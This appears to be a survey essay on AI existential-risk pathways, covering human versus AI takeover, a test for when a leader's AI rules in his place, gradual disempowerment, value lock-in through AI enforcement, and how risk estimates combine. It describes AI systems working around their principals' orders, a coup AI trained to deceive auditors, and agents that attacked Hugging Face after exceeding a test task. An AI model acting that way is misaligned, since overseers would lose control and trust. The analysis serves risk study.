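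Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note from the group where Hadshar works, considers whether a bad ruler would behave better once secure in power. Many people behave badly because it gets them something, and someone who already has everything may have less reason to. This would not apply to a ruler who enjoyed cruelty or wanted revenge. The note leans toward the view that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans, partly because developers train AI to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness in humans.

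That comparison is doubtful. If an AI took over, its training would have failed in at least one important respect, so the good behavior of other models is little evidence of how it would behave. The note also concedes that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives this worry some support, since the agents that carried it out were trying to pass a test.

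Even a well-meaning ruler could go wrong. Good intentions may not last once breaking a promise has no consequences, and a ruler whom nobody can contradict may never discover a moral mistake. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the Romans or the Victorians had been able to make their moral blind spots permanent. A ruler could guard against this by inviting criticism and sharing power, but would then have to accept being overruled.

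Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Under a benevolent oligarchy, a few humans would still decide where civilization was heading. Whether humanity as a whole would have lost its influence depends on whether most people need to have a say, not on how well they live. Bales cites Toby Ord's example of a permanent and dystopian dictatorship, which leaves open how to classify a permanent but pleasant one. Anyone who gives a probability for this pathway should therefore say whether it includes pleasant dictatorships.

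### When the leader's AI makes every decision

Suppose a president takes over a country with the help of an AI system. The system then writes the laws, commands the army and chooses the officials, and the president approves everything it proposes. It is unclear whether the president or the AI rules the country.

One way to distinguish power concentration from an AI takeover is to ask what would happen if the president and the AI system disagreed. If the system would comply when the president rejected a plan or decided to replace it, this is power concentration, because the president has only delegated the work. If the system would find a way around the president's orders, this is an AI takeover, even if the president still gives speeches and believes he is in charge. A misaligned system might keep a human leader in place for years, for example because other governments would rather negotiate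 with a person.

Outsiders could not apply this test until a disagreement occurred, and the president might not know the answer either. A forecaster can still divide the probability between the two pathways. If the chance of an AI-enabled coup is 6 percent, and the AI would refuse to give up control in a quarter of those cases, then 4.5 percentage points count toward power concentration and 1.5 toward takeover.

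A coup may also make it easier for AI to take control. The plotters would have to give the system a lot of power, and they could not ask many people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the coup. They might also train it to deceive auditors, which would be dangerous if its loyalty proved false. Audits and better security inside AI companies could therefore reduce both risks.

The test gives no answer after the president dies. If the system continues to carry out his wishes and nobody else can change its instructions, no living person is in control. The case still fits better under power concentration, because the system is pursuing the goals its operator gave it.

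## Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control of society even if no person or AI system tries to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen as AI replaces people in one role after another, each time because it does the job better or more cheaply. People may still vote, own property and hold office at the end of this process, but their wishes would have little effect on what happens.

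### How the argument works

Economies, states and cultures serve people today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also depend on people to do the work and the thinking. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without it. Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Large social systems broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
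2. They do so because people steer them and because they depend on human labor and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so when one drifts away from human interests, the others tend to follow.
6. If they all drift far enough, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and might be unable even to keep themselves alive.

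Workers receive about 60 percent of US output as pay, according to the 2024 figures Kulveit and colleagues use. If AI did the work, most people would lose that income and, with it, their influence over what companies produce. Government officials would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, and the state would need its citizens less.

The cultural part of the argument is less familiar. Until now, an ideology that made its followers unable to support themselves has tended to die out with them. If machines did all the work, a society could adopt ideas that were terrible for people and still prosper economically. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson calls this a great point, though he rejects much of the overall argument.

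The fifth claim is that the three problems reinforce one another. Companies that need few workers can lobby for rules that favor automation, and the resulting growth gives governments a reason to loosen the rules further. AI-made media could persuade people that these changes are sensible. One defender of the argument, commenting on Davidson's post, worried most that the public would come to think it good to give AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible.

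People who dismiss a problem in one system often assume that another system will fix it. An economist may expect the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist may expect a healthy public culture to hold the state accountable. Kulveit calls this a shell game in a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to someone who can explain why a particular safeguard would keep working when the other systems fail.

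Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power shrinks even though they may be getting richer, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need.

### Earlier versions of the idea

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. Machine learning improves by trial and error, so it works best when someone can score the result quickly. A system can learn to win votes for a candidate by trying thousands of messages, but it can't learn in the same way to help a voter decide whether that candidate would create the kind of society the voter wants.

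The gap between the measure and the goal grows as AI becomes more powerful. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might prevent crimes, or it might discourage people from reporting them. At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually the systems become too complex for anyone to correct without more AI, which people must also train on an imperfect measure. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and any country that slowed down would fall behind.

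Human institutions have always optimized for imperfect measures, so the scenario depends on machine learning making the problem much worse. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this is likely enough to worry about.

Christiano described what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that success at this would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

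The second forerunner is the "production web", the network of automated companies that Critch and Russell also describe. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells the story in several versions. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another, and in a third, banks also automate to keep up with their customers. In every version, competition favors the companies that automate further, and they end up using up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

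Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going. Similarly, shutting down or reforming one automated company would leave the others on course. Courts would have trouble stopping them because US antitrust law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers would be getting cheap goods.

Competition alone doesn't explain why the owners lose out. A fully automated company that stayed loyal to its shareholders could trade in the same network, produce just as efficiently and spend the profits as the shareholders wished. Critch's ending therefore requires loyal AI to be more expensive, or owners to care too little about the distant future. He cites an example of such an owner from the research group AI Impacts, in which a man called Bob gets a great business while the AI gains control of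 the future.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the decisive and accumulative risk hypotheses. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, such as an attack by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

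Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it fragile.

Accumulative risk can unfold quickly, although the names "decisive" and "accumulative" suggest a difference in speed. In Critch's "flash economy", automated organizations have deals with almost every major company by day 150, and early in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories. The process is the same as in his slow stories. Conversely, a decisive attack could follow decades of quiet preparation.

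The difference is whether the final event would have been a catastrophe in a healthy society. Suppose a major shock arrives once a decade. A society with a 99 percent chance of recovering from each shock has a 95 percent chance of getting through five of them. If earlier harms have reduced its chance of recovering from each shock to 80 percent, its chance of getting through all five falls to 33 percent.

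"Accumulative" describes a pattern of causes rather than a single pathway. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes both bioterrorism, which is misuse, and mass unemployment, which is not. An analyst who listed "accumulative risk" next to misuse would count some catastrophes twice.

Kulveit's scenario, gradual disempowerment, has a better claim to be a pathway than Kasirzadeh's. It has its own mechanism, in which society stops needing people, and it leads to permanent disempowerment without requiring a triggering event or a collapse. Critics often discuss the two scenarios together as "gradual" ones, which makes the distinction easy to miss.

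### Whether people have to be useful

An obvious objection to the second claim is that modern economies already support large numbers of people who don't work, including many who never will. If society looked after only the people it needed, it would not support them.

In the discussion of Kulveit's follow-up post, one commenter replies that people who work care about relatives who don't, so those who can't work are protected by others who have some leverage. The commenter also points out that societies have killed or sterilized people they considered a burden, often when resources weren't short.

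We cannot tell from history how much of this protection comes from usefulness and how much from decency, because there has never been a society in which nearly everyone was useless. Decency might be enough to keep people alive. Davidson expects that supporting everyone alive today would be very cheap in a world rich with AI, and even fairly indifferent rulers might pay for it. But people who live on someone else's generosity have little influence, so this objection applies more strongly to extinction than to disempowerment.

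### Ownership, taxes and votes

Davidson's main economic objection is that wages lost by workers go to the owners of the machines, not to the machines themselves. If pay fell from 60 to 5 percent of output and AI systems owned nothing, people would still receive all the income, though most of it would go to a small minority. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition among their many copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He thinks the result would be extreme inequality among humans.

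To spread the income, he also suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on yearly decisions by politicians.

Kulveit replied that property rights and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Today, someone who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but a person who lives entirely on investments has nothing to fall back on. He also cited an essay by Beren Millidge on how hard it is to own a representative share of an economy that technology is rapidly transforming. Another defender of the argument noted that in 2025 most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That example is weak evidence for disempowerment, because such rules also exclude AI systems and mostly help the humans who are allowed to invest.

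A better reason to doubt that ownership protects people's influence is that owners may not get what they pay for. Christiano imagined investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has changed the world. Small losses of control could add up. If people's share of effective control fell by 2 percent a year, they would have 36 percent of it left after 50 years and 13 percent after a century, even if they never sold a share.

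Voting raises a similar question, because people can keep formal power after losing real power. Kulveit's example is the British monarchy. The tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. On that reading, the history resembles an AI takeover more than a gradual loss of influence.

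Both are partly right. The monarchy shows that an office can survive after losing its power, but it is poor evidence that the holder won't notice or resist. Voters might resist too, and Davidson suggests giving every citizen an AI system that represents their political interests. These systems would help most while governments still had to respond to voters.

### Whether AI advisers would warn people

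If AI systems were honest and far more capable than human experts, they could warn leaders that current policies would end in disaster. Davidson thinks the leaders would then act. He expects only a few countries and companies to matter, and none of their leaders would want to lose power. He also points out that a gradual process leaves time to study it and respond, which is a reason to work on more sudden dangers first.

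Warning people about the loss of human influence solves the problem only if they are giving up that influence by mistake. Two rival companies might each earn 10 a year while both keep humans in charge of major decisions. If only one hands those decisions to AI, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. If both do, each earns 6. An honest adviser would have to tell each company that it would earn more this year by handing over those decisions, whatever its rival does.

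Davidson answers that the companies will deal with each other repeatedly. A company that gains 2 by breaking an agreement this year would lose 4 in every later year once its rival did the same. Both companies therefore have a good reason to cooperate, provided that they can detect cheating and that moving first doesn't bring a permanent lead. Rapid AI progress makes the second condition doubtful.

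Defenders of the argument point to other obstacles. Leaders already appoint bad advisers when good ones are available. They may also fail to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, even when it would benefit everyone. Some might knowingly agree to let their AI do as it pleases after a century in exchange for staying rich and powerful until then.

The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit means AI that does what its developer wants and approves, and he expects an institution's AI to serve the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. Davidson asks why those people wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI researchers could work on the problem while the process unfolded. A defender replied that businesses might not adopt more faithful systems if they performed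 worse.

Davidson then tried to construct the best case for the other side. He imagined a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, where most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, and the few who want the truth can't persuade the rest. He found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite solved alignment were ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He described these as rough notes after a couple of days' work.

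By contrast, Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome unless something more dramatic happens first, even if AI is aligned with its users.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. Before very advanced AI arrives, the expectation of it could itself cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

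This is a gap in the fifth claim, which holds only if the harmful feedback is stronger than the resistance. But opposition doesn't always succeed. Christiano expected populist movements for reform, but thought most would be misdirected because people would have only a vague sense of what had gone wrong. In one of Critch's scenarios, citizens demand that their governments shut down the automated companies, but the governments can't do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

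Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when people have more leverage but less evidence of danger. It could also replace one risk with another, since a government that used emergency powers to bring AI companies under control might stop the gradual loss of human influence but create a dictatorship.

### Signs to watch for

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence in the economy, culture and the state. Their argument makes different predictions from those of its critics about several things that people could observe:

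| What to watch | Evidence for the argument | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labor's share of income | A long fall as AI spreads | A stable share despite widespread automation |
| What the economy produces | More output goes to machines and less to people | Consumers continue to buy most of it |
| Taxes on AI | Governments avoid them for fear of losing business | Governments collect them and pay the money out |
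| Public opinion | Large majorities fail to change AI policy | Voters obtain costly restrictions |
| Reversibility | Institutions can't take decisions back from AI | They do so and cope |

The economic measures have the clearest starting points. Workers receive 60 percent of US output, and Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of it. A fall in either share would not by itself show that people are losing influence. Labor's share could fall because a few owners were getting richer, and consumption's share could fall during a construction boom that later benefits consumers. The most informative sign is whether people can still reverse the changes, because the argument depends on their being unable to.

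Influence over people's thinking is harder to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, warns against treating every case of deference as a loss of power. Following a chatbot's advice is a problem if it leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or value judgments that aren't really their own. The study also predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI, and only later with AI working alone, so people who don't use AI could at first lose influence to those who do.

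*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems. The paper suggests tracking the same systems over time to detect a loss of control before the worst effects occur. Without an agreed threshold, supporters of the idea could treat almost any increase in automation as confirmation, and critics could dismiss it as ordinary delegation.

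### Two worlds

In one scenario, AI does nearly all the work and most people live comfortably on payments from the state. A few hundred owners of AI companies, none of whom plotted to take power, decide what the economy produces and which laws pass.

In a second scenario, the same owners still hold their shares and attend meetings. Their AI systems present them with plans too complex to judge, and any company that rejects its plan loses its business to a rival. When the owners try to slow the construction of new factories, suppliers and regulators, which also run on AI, work around the delay. Nobody can change the overall direction, even though no AI system is trying to gain power.

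These worlds differ in whether any group of people could change society's course if they agreed to. In the first world the owners could, so it belongs under power concentration, even though it came about gradually. In the second nobody could, so it is gradual disempowerment. If the AI systems blocked the owners to protect their own power, it would be an AI takeover.

The first world could turn into the second if the owners lost their own influence. An analyst should count this as gradual disempowerment if the owners could have restored other people's influence until then, because the loss became permanent for everyone only when the owners lost theirs. If most people had no way to regain influence even while the owners were in charge, the catastrophe had already happened, as power concentration.

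The second world might not be permanent either. If governments could still agree to close the factories and accept several years of hardship, the loss of control would not yet be an existential catastrophe.

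## Whether lock-in is a pathway or a property of outcomes

Lock-in is a state of the world that people are very unlikely ever to reverse. Some researchers list it as a pathway to catastrophe, alongside misuse and AI takeover, while others treat it as a stage that any of those pathways can reach. Listing it as a separate pathway can inflate the estimate of total risk, because an analyst may count the same permanent dictatorship under both "power concentration" and "lock-in".

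### Measuring lock-in by the chance of exit

No regime is certain to last, so it helps to consider the probability p that a regime ends in a given year. If p is the same every year, the regime lasts 1/p years on average and has a (1 − p)^n chance of surviving n years.

| Chance of ending each year | Average length | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% | 1 in 600 million | Practically never |
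| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 1 million years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A regime with a 2 percent chance of ending each year almost never lasts 1,000 years. Lowering that annual chance to 0.01 percent gives it about a 90 percent chance of lasting that long. There is no threshold at which lock-in begins. The 0.01 percent regime would look permanent to everyone now alive, but it would probably end within 10,000 years.

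Nobody knows the yearly chance that a future regime will end, and averaging the possible rates understates its chance of lasting very long. Suppose there is a 90 percent probability that AI changes nothing and the yearly chance stays at 2 percent, and a 10 percent probability that AI lowers it to 0.01 percent. The regime then has about a 9 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Averaging the two rates first, to 1.8 percent, would put that chance near zero. Even a person who doubts that AI will stabilize regimes therefore can't ignore very long-lived ones.

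The answer also depends on what has to end for lock-in to be over. In China, dynasties rose and fell for more than 2,000 years while rule by emperors continued. Values can outlive a government too. The economist Robin Hanson complained in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that the phrase "value lock-in" mixes up different things.

He was responding to the philosopher William MacAskill, who has since become wary of the term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that if lock-in means a state nobody can leave, rule by a dictator who could change his mind but never does would not count. The yearly chance of exit avoids that problem because it concerns only whether the regime will end.

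Defining lock-in as the persistence of a particular state of the world leaves out some cases. Suppose either the United States or China will dominate the world after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might change many times afterward, so no particular state would persist, but which country won could still affect how good the future is. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) therefore defines lock-in as a moment before which there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and after which far fewer possibilities remain.

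MacAskill considers this the best definition he knows, but sees no clear threshold for how much uncertainty has to disappear. He prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that might easily not have happened, last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably make the future better or worse.

Two weaker meanings are also common, neither of which has to be permanent. Jedlička explains that social scientists use "lock-in" for choices that become hard to reverse because of sunk costs, routines and the difficulty of getting everyone to switch. In *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI lock-in" for reliance on AI that leaves people without the skills to manage on their own.

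### How AI could lower the chance of exit

Many emperors would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists what stopped them. Rulers died, and their heirs did things differently. New generations replaced old ones, no government could keep track of everything, natural disasters upset the existing order, and rival states could attack. Karnofsky thinks advanced technology could remove most of these sources of change, though he is less sure about rivals.

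The argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, as MacAskill retells it, explains how a dominant world power could use AI to preserve a constitution:

1. It trains an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It puts the system in charge of the country, or builds all military and police robots to obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the system in several places.
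4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

Backups work because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance per year of becoming corrupted, and engineers repair damaged copies every year to match the majority. A single copy would probably be corrupted within a century, but a majority of five copies would be corrupted in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. However, backups also preserve any mistake in the original, so a system with a slightly wrong goal would keep that goal.

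The people who enforce a regime's rules grow old and sometimes change sides, but copies of an AI system need not. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AI to imitate his personality and had given its copies every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Technology might also keep a human ruler alive indefinitely. It might even let rulers choose the values of the next generation, which could consist mostly of AI systems, so that citizens would approve of the dictatorship and it wouldn't need secret police.

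Some of the tools needed for lock-in would also have legitimate uses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that better surveillance could help a regime entrench itself, but could also help catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup. A government might build a surveillance system to stop these threats and later use it to entrench itself.

Foreign rivals are harder to deal with than internal threats. Suppose a regime's 2 percent yearly chance of ending consists of 1 percentage point from succession struggles, 0.7 from revolts and 0.3 from foreign attack. If AI eliminated the first two, the regime would last about 333 years on average, but it would have only a 5 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

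Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can control its domain and permanently prevent threats to its supremacy. A singleton could be a world democracy, a tyranny, an AI system or a set of global norms that includes the means to enforce them. It could end arms races and solve other problems that separate countries can't. Only its supremacy has to be permanent, so a world democracy could keep changing its laws. But no outside power could bring down a repressive singleton.

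A regime could also be safe from rivals without ruling them. Karnofsky suggests that the major powers might divide up the galaxy and make enforceable promises to stay out of one another's territory, or that settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill adds that two countries could build their armies' AI systems to obey a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's.

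A ruler wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is secure for only 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. If the yearly chance of losing power began at 2 percent and halved every decade, the government would have about a 67 percent chance of never losing it. Most of the risk of losing power would come in the first 20 years, so a government might in effect be locked in long before anyone had built the technology to make it permanent.

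All these mechanisms that rely on AI enforcement require systems that keep pursuing the goal their makers chose. Developers are far from being able to guarantee this for 1,000 years, since the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went beyond their assigned task within a single test. A ruler who tried to lock in a constitution before solving this problem might give control of the world to an AI system with different goals.

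### Two ways of counting it

People who regard lock-in as a pathway point out that it doesn't require a disaster. Governments might adopt a mediocre or mistaken set of values, build AI systems to uphold it, and never be able to correct it, without anyone seizing power or any system disobeying. An analyst who looked only for takeovers, wars and coups would miss this. Grey and Segerie give value lock-in its own entry.

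Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, gives an example in which people knowingly accept such a loss. Terrorists can make weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. If a good future is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99, and accepting it has an expected value of 95. Accepting it is therefore the worse choice, even though it leads to nothing that most people would call a catastrophe.

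On the other view, lock-in makes an earlier harm permanent. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account of gradual disempowerment, losing every realistic way to restore human influence is a separate step that follows the erosion of that influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) treats value lock-in as one of three mechanisms that together make disempowerment irreversible. On this view, each pathway's contribution to existential risk is the chance of the harm multiplied by the chance that nobody ever reverses it, as in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula for catastrophes.

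A separate line for lock-in would repeat what the second factor already includes. Suppose the chance of a permanent AI takeover is 5 percent, of a permanent dictatorship 3 percent and of permanent gradual disempowerment 2 percent, with no overlap. Suppose a disastrous mistake about values also has a 1 percent chance of becoming permanent without any of these. The total is 11 percent. Adding a line for lock-in that contains every permanent outcome would raise the total to 21 percent, because it would count the first three outcomes twice. Leaving out lock-in would lower it to 10 percent, because no line would cover the mistake about values.

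How much this omission matters depends on how bad such mistakes tend to be. MacAskill and Assadi expect permanent losses of many sizes. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of their argument, suspects that most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse would destroy more than 90 percent of its value, and so would be existential catastrophes. In that case, the usual categories capture most of what is at stake. But if MacAskill and Assadi are right, summing probabilities is the wrong way to assess many of these futures, because a permanent 5 percent loss isn't an existential catastrophe and shouldn't count as much as one.

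### Four cases

Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that a small group uses AI to take over the world, and a 25 percent chance that a group that succeeds is never removed. Power concentration then contributes 1 percentage point to existential risk, and a separate entry for lock-in would count it twice. The two probabilities are still worth estimating separately because different measures affect them. Audits for hidden loyalties make a takeover less likely, while hidden refuges and independent stores of knowledge might make one easier to undo. The group could also decide to give up power.

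A world that permanently banned torture and slavery would be locked in to that extent, and most people would be glad of it. Lock-in therefore isn't a harm in itself, which counts against listing it beside war and misuse. But a constitution meant to entrench rights could also entrench injustice. The original US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. An AI system that enforced such a clause with no end date would have protected a terrible injustice. A future constitution might guarantee rights to every human and none to digital minds, which could be a disaster if those minds can suffer.

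In Amodei's scenario, several AI-backed powers can't defeat one another but can repress their own people. The harm belongs under power concentration, and the stalemate makes it more likely that the harm will last. The world as a whole would be less stable than any single power. If there were five powers and each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each year, each would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but the chance that all five did would be below 1 percent.

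If the powers could still harm one another, competition might lock in a direction that none of them chose. Karnofsky discusses a critique on the blog Overcoming Bias that predicts a future populated almost entirely by beings that work nearly all the time, because only they can survive the competition. Governments might come and go in such a world without changing its direction. An analyst could count this under gradual disempowerment, whose mechanism is similar.

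Lock-in could result from premature agreement on the wrong values. In 2045, for example, the world's governments might negotiate in good faith, agree on how society should treat people, animals and machines, and build AI systems to enforce the agreement forever. Even if the AI systems did as they were told, the agreement would still have moral blind spots, as Grey and Segerie think AI systems trained in the 1960s would have had. Later generations who discovered these blind spots could not correct them.

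A defender of the last-stage view could rightly reply that the wrong values are the harm, and that lock-in only prevents people from correcting them. But no other pathway includes this future, so an analyst still has to count it somewhere. The simplest solution is to add an entry for mistaken values that become permanent without a takeover, a war or a seizure of power. Calling the entry "lock-in" would invite people to put permanent dictatorships there too.

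The right size for the entry is open to dispute. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* points out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which decision-making procedure, to make permanent. If a single country were dominant, it wouldn't need the others' consent, but the analyst would first have to ask whether it had gained its position by seizing power.

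### Whether anything can last forever

Nearly everything in history has changed, and one might expect this to continue. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) criticizes three claims behind the comparison: that society is relatively easy to shape now, that people can shape its future values, and that society tends to become rigid after periods when it is easy to shape.

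MacAskill replies that past change is weak evidence that change will continue once its causes are gone. A roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. The analogy shows that turmoil can end in stability, though not that it will. The stronger part of his reply is the list of causes that technology could remove, which critics can test by naming a cause that would remain.

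One commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests two ways lock-in under an AI ruler could end. Rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, so the ruler might eventually end its own regime by accident. It would also keep learning, which could change what its concepts mean and therefore what it values.

Random behavior may not end the regime quickly. If it gave the regime a one in a million chance of ending each year, the regime would last a million years on average, several times as long as our species has existed. Changing concepts are a harder problem for anyone who wants permanence. The original copy could judge whether later versions had drifted, but an AI system from 2045 might not understand a question about a form of life that first appeared in 3045. If the enforcers update their concepts, their values may change, but if they don't, they may apply the old rules in ways their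 makers would have found absurd and so lock in something nobody wanted.

MacAskill and Assadi add that people who think only extinction has predictable lasting effects must apply that view to AI takeover too. A takeover might leave behind a thriving civilization of machines. If lasting differences between civilizations can't be predicted, these skeptics have no reason to expect the machines' civilization to remain worse than ours, and so they lose the usual long-term argument for preventing a takeover. This doesn't prove that lock-in is possible, but it means skeptics can't reject lock-in and keep the rest of their list of risks unchanged. They could still oppose a takeover because of what it would do to people now alive.

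### Whether some lock-in is desirable

Anyone who believes that torture is wrong has a reason to ban it permanently. MacAskill acknowledges that leaving values open can look reckless, since a free society that refuses to entrench itself might one day fall to fascists. But fascists can reason the same way about liberals, and both sides would feel certain. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he argued that we know too little about the best possible future to aim directly at it, and that fixing today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone notices them.

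Leaving everything open is an unstable alternative to lock-in. Karnofsky observes that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to choose it, and that choosing it even briefly may be irreversible. If an open society had a 0.5 percent chance of locking itself in each year, the chance that it would do so within 500 years would be 92 percent. People who wanted to keep the future open would therefore have to entrench at least the rules that keep it open, such as a ban on building armies that obey one person forever.

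Such rules are also a form of lock-in, but a mistake in them is easier to correct than a mistake in a complete moral code, because they leave people free to argue and to change other laws. MacAskill and Assadi also propose that major treaties, especially on digital minds and resources in space, should lapse unless governments renew them. A renewal date keeps a bad agreement from lasting by default, but it also gives each generation a chance to abandon a good one. The case for renewal dates is therefore weakest for rules that protect people who might lose the vote.

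## How the pathways combine

The chance that at least one pathway ends in catastrophe depends not only on the probability of each pathway, but also on how often the pathways would occur together and whether one makes another more or less likely.

### Why separate estimates don't fix the total

Suppose an analyst lists 18 risks and gives each a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is 0.9^18, or 15 percent, so the total risk is 85 percent.

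The total could also be as low as 10 percent, if all 18 catastrophes would happen in exactly the same circumstances. It could be as high as 100 percent if no two of the first ten could happen together, because their individual risks of 10 percent would then add up to 100. The 18 estimates are the same in each case, so they show only that the total is at least as large as the largest single risk and no larger than the sum.

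The range is narrower when the risks are few and small. Four pathways at 5, 3, 2 and 1 percent give a total between 5 and 11 percent, depending on how they are related, and 10.6 percent if they are independent. This twofold range is much smaller than the uncertainty about takeover alone in Carlsmith's product of six premises, which ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. Dependence matters most to people who think the risks are large or who list many of them.

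*Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticizes the common practice of treating existential risks as nearly independent hazards and measuring how much each adds to the total. Asking which risk is biggest makes sense only if the risks can be separated this way. Treating an asteroid and a volcanic eruption as separate risks does little harm, because their causes are unrelated. The criticism applies more strongly to AI, because every pathway starts with the same technology and often with the same few companies and governments.

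### How the order of removal changes each share

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) explains why there may be no single answer to how much of the total risk each individual risk accounts for. Following his approach, if two independent risks are 10 and 20 percent, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, so the total risk is 28 percent.

Eliminating the 10 percent risk lowers the total from 28 to 20 percent, a cut of 8 points. But if someone has already eliminated the 20 percent risk, eliminating the 10 percent risk lowers the total from 10 percent to zero, a cut of 10 points. The 2-point difference is the chance that both catastrophes would have happened, in which case preventing only one achieves nothing.

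An analyst can make the shares add up by averaging over the two orders, which gives 9 points to the smaller risk and 19 to the larger. Economists call this average a Shapley value. The resulting shares can be shown in a pie chart, but no actual project would cut the risk by 9 points. Assigning each mixed case to a single pathway has the same drawback. The problem is familiar in medical statistics, where curing a disease saves fewer people than the disease kills because some of those patients would soon have died of something else.

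The order in which risks are eliminated matters much more when the risks are large. Independent risks of 10 and 90 percent combine to a total risk of 91 percent. Eliminating the smaller one lowers the total by 1 percentage point if it is eliminated first and by 10 points if it is eliminated last. Eliminating the larger one first lowers the total by 81 points, which is 81 times as much as eliminating the smaller one first, even though the larger risk is only nine times as likely.

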